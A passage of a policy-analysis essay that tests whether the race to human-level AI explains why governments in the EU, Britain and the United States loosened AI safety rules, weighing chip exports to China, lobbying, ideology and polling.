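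| Question | If the race is the main cause | If something else is |
|---|---|---|
| Who loosens rules? | Mainly countries that could be first | Also countries with no real chance |
| Which rules go first? | Those that cost leading developers the most time | Those that many businesses or voters dislike |
| Do officials act consistently? | They also deny their rival advanced chips | They sell chips when that pays |
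| When do rules loosen? | Soon after a rival's advance | After elections, slumps or lobbying campaigns |

A government can have several motives at once, so a failed prediction is evidence against the race being the main cause, but does not prove that the race had no influence.

### Countries that cannot expect to be first

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent, which left 10 percent for all other countries. If a country has almost no chance of coming first, adopting a safety rule cannot reduce that chance by much. Its d in the inequality d × V > H is therefore close to zero, and the racing argument gives it no reason to weaken its rules.

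Many such countries have become less keen on AI safety anyway. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, produced a code of conduct for AI developers that dealt mostly with risks, but its 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". Japan passed a law to promote AI research and use. South Korea's new AI law did impose duties, though some commentators called it far friendlier to innovation than the European Union's.

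The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Many of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The Act set most of these duties to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, to start in August 2027. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, but the standards came late.

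In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, refused, but in November it proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline. It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, or by 12 months, to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

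The Commission said that companies could not comply with unfinished standards, and that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive. It expected the whole digital package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The new dates hold even if the standards arrive early, so the delay appears to be partly a wait for standards and partly a deliberate choice to cut costs.

Since December 2, 2026, the amendment has also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators wanted the ban after Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's network X, produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people early that year. The ban places little burden on developers of advanced AI, so it is consistent with almost any explanation of why the EU delayed its other rules.

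Britain's delay is easier to classify. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had put the bill off, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and partly because they feared driving AI companies away. That June, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, decided to wait for a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which added at least another year. The government had a large majority and could have introduced a short bill, so the delay was deliberate. But the government was waiting for the United States, and nobody in it claimed that a few extra months would let Britain build human-level AI before China.

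The race might still have weakened European rules indirectly, through American pressure. Kraus notes that the Trump administration lobbied against parts of the AI Act and threatened tariffs over foreign rules that harm American technology companies. He attributes this pressure partly to competition with China, and partly to resentment of European fines and a general distrust of international bodies.

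France changed its position before Trump returned to office, so American pressure cannot explain the change. In 2022 France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them, so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI". In between, the French AI company Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and President Macron's former minister for digital affairs, warned that expensive rules "could kill Mistral". France was protecting a promising company in a commercial race, and it could do so without believing that the winner would dominate the world.

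### Which rules governments cut

The EU postponed its rules for hiring software and medical devices, but not its duties for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Those developers have had to test for serious risks, report incidents and protect their models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. A government trying to build human-level AI first would have postponed the developers' duties instead, since software that ranks job applicants has almost no effect on who wins that race.

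The American record is similar. Repealing Biden's reporting requirement saved developers a few days at most, and the proposed ban on state laws would mostly have blocked rules on uses such as hiring and facial recognition.

However, a fair test of the racing explanation has to look beyond existing rules. The rules that would delay AI development most, such as licensing, a long wait or a halt to training, hardly exist anywhere, so governments have almost none to repeal. A racing government would stop them from being adopted, and some governments have tried to. Trump's testing order, for example, rules out mandatory licensing. But legislatures rarely impose such drastic measures on any industry, so the absence of these rules is weak evidence of a race.

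The Trump administration has also tried to speed up the construction of data centres. In July 2025, at an event called "Winning the AI Race", Trump signed an order to speed up their environmental permits. Permits and power connections can delay a large site by months or years, so the order may have helped American developers more than all the repeals of AI rules combined. This is what one would expect of a government in a race, but Trump has also sped up permits for mines and oil wells, which he would have wanted even without a race with China.

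### Selling chips to the rival

A government that opposes safety rules because they would slow it in the AI race should also refuse to sell its rival the means to catch up. According to estimates Scott Alexander used, large legal sales of advanced chips would shrink the American advantage far more than state safety laws would.

The Biden administration restricted exports of the best AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A rule published the next month required officials to judge each application on its merits, where previously they had presumed refusal. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports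 that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control office, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

By May 11, 2026, his office had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) gives these figures from a congressional committee's report. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Defense Department has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military.

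Far fewer chips reached China than the United States had approved. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter before it stopped shipping them. At a guessed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9 percent of the number approved. The United States therefore gave up much less of its lead than its policy allowed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed weak Chinese demand, and officials had not withdrawn their permission.

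In November, the Commerce Department tightened American policy by limiting AI chip sales to overseas data centres that serve companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. The rule is meant to stop companies from using the chips "to train advanced SI models", according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). SI is the administration's abbreviation for Super Intelligence. Four days later, Bessent said older chips like the H200 needed no further restrictions.

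Congress wants to go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, while H200 sales would remain possible case by case. The immediate cause was an American investigation into whether Megaspeed, a customer of Nvidia in Singapore, had diverted chips to China, rather than a Chinese advance in AI. Deccan Chronicle had expected the resulting scandal to help such bills, in *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

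David Sacks defends the chip sales to China using a different idea of winning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as saying that victory means "the world runs on the American technology stack". He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a stronger reason to make its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction.

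These views are coherent, but they differ from the racing argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) distinguishes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first to build superintelligence overpowers everyone else, from a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much of people's work without overturning the balance of power. Sacks and Krishnan sound closer to the replacement doctrine. Someone who holds it can consistently sell chips to China, but has given up premise 2. The prize is then a larger share of a world market, which a law that adds 1 percent to training costs hardly threatens.

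Biden's officials took the dominance doctrine more seriously. Transformer reports that many of them came to think AGI might arrive soon and give the first country a lasting advantage. They restricted chip exports and required developers to report their safety tests. So the administration that believed more strongly in the race had the stricter rules. This compares only two administrations, which differ in many other ways, but it shows that a government can believe in the race and still regulate.

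### When a rival makes an advance

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order. A week later, Nvidia's shares lost a record amount of value in one day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Sacks said the model proved that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But Republicans had promised the repeal in 2024, so R1 could not have caused it.

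The attempts to block state laws came after both the release of DeepSeek's R1 and a change of government. Fear of DeepSeek may have helped them, but the timing does not show whether it mattered more than the change of government.

The release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a better test, because the same president was in office before and after. News outlets ran headlines saying that China had caught up, but none of the six main federal attempts to loosen or prevent AI rules came after the release. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, though he later softened his tone. Still, the federal government had few binding AI rules left to loosen by then.

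A surprising new model can make officials fear either their rivals or the model itself. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had opposite effects in China and Europe. China softened its draft rule on generative AI between April and July 2023, when its companies were well behind, and this case best fits the racing explanation. European legislators spent the same year adding duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act. In Washington, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in 2026 led to more government testing.

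### Lobbying and election money

Companies have used competition with China to argue for many different policies. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, as saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite it to support every request, including looser copyright rules and more government use of AI.

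The technology industry also spends heavily on politics. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that it said would help China. Meta started two super PACs of its own. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2025 that technology companies and their associations spent €151 million a year lobbying the EU.

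Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alex Karp of the defence contractor Palantir. Together they gave $8 million of the $239 million the fund raised, or about 3 percent. The money may have got the donors a hearing, but it seems unlikely to have decided policy. Appointments probably matter more. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was a manager at the AI company Scale AI. People with such careers may share the industry's opinions without anyone having to lobby them.

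Lobbying fits the results of the earlier tests better than the race to human-level AI does. It can explain why the same administration weakened AI rules and allowed chip sales, since companies wanted both. It can also explain why France changed its mind after Mistral raised money, and why the EU gave ordinary businesses the delay they had asked for.

But spending shows what companies wanted, not whether it changed anyone's vote. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill but gave a different reason, and a year later he signed SB 53. The Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws even though technology companies supported it.

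The industry is divided too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI rules. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has long paid for work on the dangers of AI and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

### Growth, ideology and unfinished business

European governments gave economic growth most openly as their reason. In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of excessive regulation. Kraus adds that AI had become visibly useful and profitable by 2025, and that optimism about AI products had risen by ten percentage points in France and Germany since 2022. A finance minister could reasonably want more AI investment for these reasons even if nobody had ever thought of superintelligence.

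Ideology has mattered more in the United States. Some Republicans regard "AI safety" as another name for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz accused one AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched the Biden administration's views on race and gender. The AI Action Plan directed the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. These subjects have little to do with how fast anyone can train a model. Ideology explains well which American rules came under attack, and why Trump issued an order against "woke AI" even though it added a requirement.

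Some officials have delayed AI rules because they did not know what to require. Britain's prime minister Rishi Sunak asked in October 2023 how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. His concern was reasonable. Kraus gives the example of a law that requires one round of tests after a model's training, which would work badly if models kept learning while people used them. Uncertainty is a reason to write flexible rules or wait for evidence, but it does not explain why a government would stop collecting safety test results, which are some of the evidence it needs.

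Legislatures are also slow. The AI Act took more than three years to become law, even though most EU governments wanted such a law. Congress has debated a general data privacy law for much longer without passing one, and few people attribute that to a race with China. Congress's failure to pass a comprehensive AI law may not need a special explanation either.

These explanations can work together. A senator who dislikes regulation may listen more readily to a lobbyist, and then cite the race with China to persuade colleagues who worry about national security. The race would then have helped to weaken a rule that the senator first opposed for other reasons.

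### What critics of race talk have argued

Researchers warned about this use of the race before ChatGPT existed. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race. An actual race might make conflict more likely and lead developers to cut corners on safety, but the talk could do harm even if nobody was racing, by making careful debate seem like a luxury. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) adds that thinking in terms of a race leads people to see ethical considerations as "impediments".

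Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor and co-author of the 2018 paper, returned to the subject in an essay called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". The fiction is that the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage, and he argues that it is dangerous because believing it could make it come true. He objects mainly to premise 1, the claim that China is racing. He does not rule out such an advantage, and Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its lead indefinitely.

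In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon, and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They say the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against oversight. Transformer's article supports this view, but it is based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other.

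In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line and that a leader's discoveries soon help its rivals. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but object that talk of a race exempts AI from the weighing of costs and benefits that governments ordinarily apply to drugs, cars and chemicals. In terms of the inequality, officials consider V but never d or H. They add that the race gives laboratories that neglect safety "a convenient alibi".

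Arbel and Tokson quote one official who did weigh the two sides, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He wrote that the military must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not fully share its users' aims. This is almost exactly premise 5, and it is some of the best evidence that the argument influences policy. But he was ordering the armed forces to adopt AI, not deciding what rules private developers should follow.

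Abiri goes further and says that officials and companies "strategically" use national security to argue for fewer rules. This is a claim about motives, and his evidence is mostly what people said. He describes Trump's first AI order as tied to outpacing China, for instance, though the order does not mention China. Similar talk has also been used to argue for more rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind in AI will be behind everywhere, and he spent much of 2023 trying to build support for AI legislation.

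Transformer acknowledges that some people who talk about a race are true believers. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing Situational Awareness, and it reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. A sceptic can say that he profits from alarming people about China, but he may also sincerely believe his forecast, since someone who believed it would invest the same way.

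Evidence that China is not racing would not prove that American officials are insincere, because they may simply be wrong. A mistaken belief can weaken a rule as much as a true one. Sincerity is easier to judge when acting on a belief requires a sacrifice. Anthropic's support for chip controls proves little, because the controls hurt its Chinese competitors. Its support for rules on its own models is better evidence, because those rules would burden Anthropic itself. An official who cites China to oppose a light reporting duty and then approves 879,868 chips for Chinese companies has not made the sacrifice the belief calls for.

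Among people with honest opinions about China, companies will tend to fund, quote and hire those whose opinions help them, so those opinions get heard more often. A government could therefore end up following commercial interests even if everyone involved said only what they believed.

### When the laboratories asked for limits

The lobbying explanation became harder to defend in 2026. According to Axios, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would bind his own company. If the American government did whatever AI companies asked, it would have begun drafting such a law, but Trump dismissed the executives' fears and Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture".

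Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The accusation has some basis, since strict rules can protect large companies from new competitors, as Vance had argued in Paris. But it fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Extensive paperwork could keep out a start-up, while the proposed waiting period would mostly delay the leading laboratories and give smaller companies time to catch up.

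The heads of the laboratories also had reasons other than shutting out newcomers to ask for a law. A law would slow their competitors too. They may have been frightened by their own models. Some may have liked the credit for asking while expecting Congress to do nothing.

Political spending gives some indication of how seriously to take the requests. Altman supported a slowdown, but OpenAI's president helped found a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules. Anthropic's donations, by contrast, matched its public position. The investors, chip makers and other technology companies that oppose regulation did not change their position in September, so lobbying, in the narrower sense of pressure from one part of the industry, remains a good explanation for why governments hold back.

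The episode also suggests that some officials hold their views independently of the leading laboratories. Sacks and the laboratories had both wanted less regulation, and he still wanted it after several of them changed sides. His reason could be a sincere fear of losing a race to AGI to China, dislike of regulation, or loyalty to the investors and companies that had not changed sides. The first is the least likely, given his defence of chip sales.

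### What voters want

The pressure for weaker rules does not seem to come from voters. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58 percent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. However, Pew did not ask them what they would give up for stricter rules, and people more readily support safety when it requires no sacrifice.

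Gallup surveyed Americans in the spring of 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. About four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so most people wanted both the rules and the lead.

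Voters still favor caution when a question mentions China, but by a smaller margin. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, asked voters what the United States should do with its lead in the technology. Fifty percent wanted to use it to stop other countries from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Twenty-three percent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. TIME, which published the results, also reported that 75 percent of both Republicans and Democrats preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI.

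The wording favored the careful approach, which included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people could choose it because they feared China. A question that offered a 60-day wait and warned that China might use the time to take the lead would probably get less support. Gallup's result is better evidence because its question asked people to choose directly between safety and speed, and its sponsor had no obvious wish to slow AI down.

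Politicians can ignore majorities who favor AI rules if those voters care more about other things. Few people choose a candidate because of AI policy, while a super PAC like Leading the Future can spend all its money on that one subject. It only needs to convince a few members of Congress that they could lose their seats if they support AI rules, and it can do this without persuading the public that the rules are bad.
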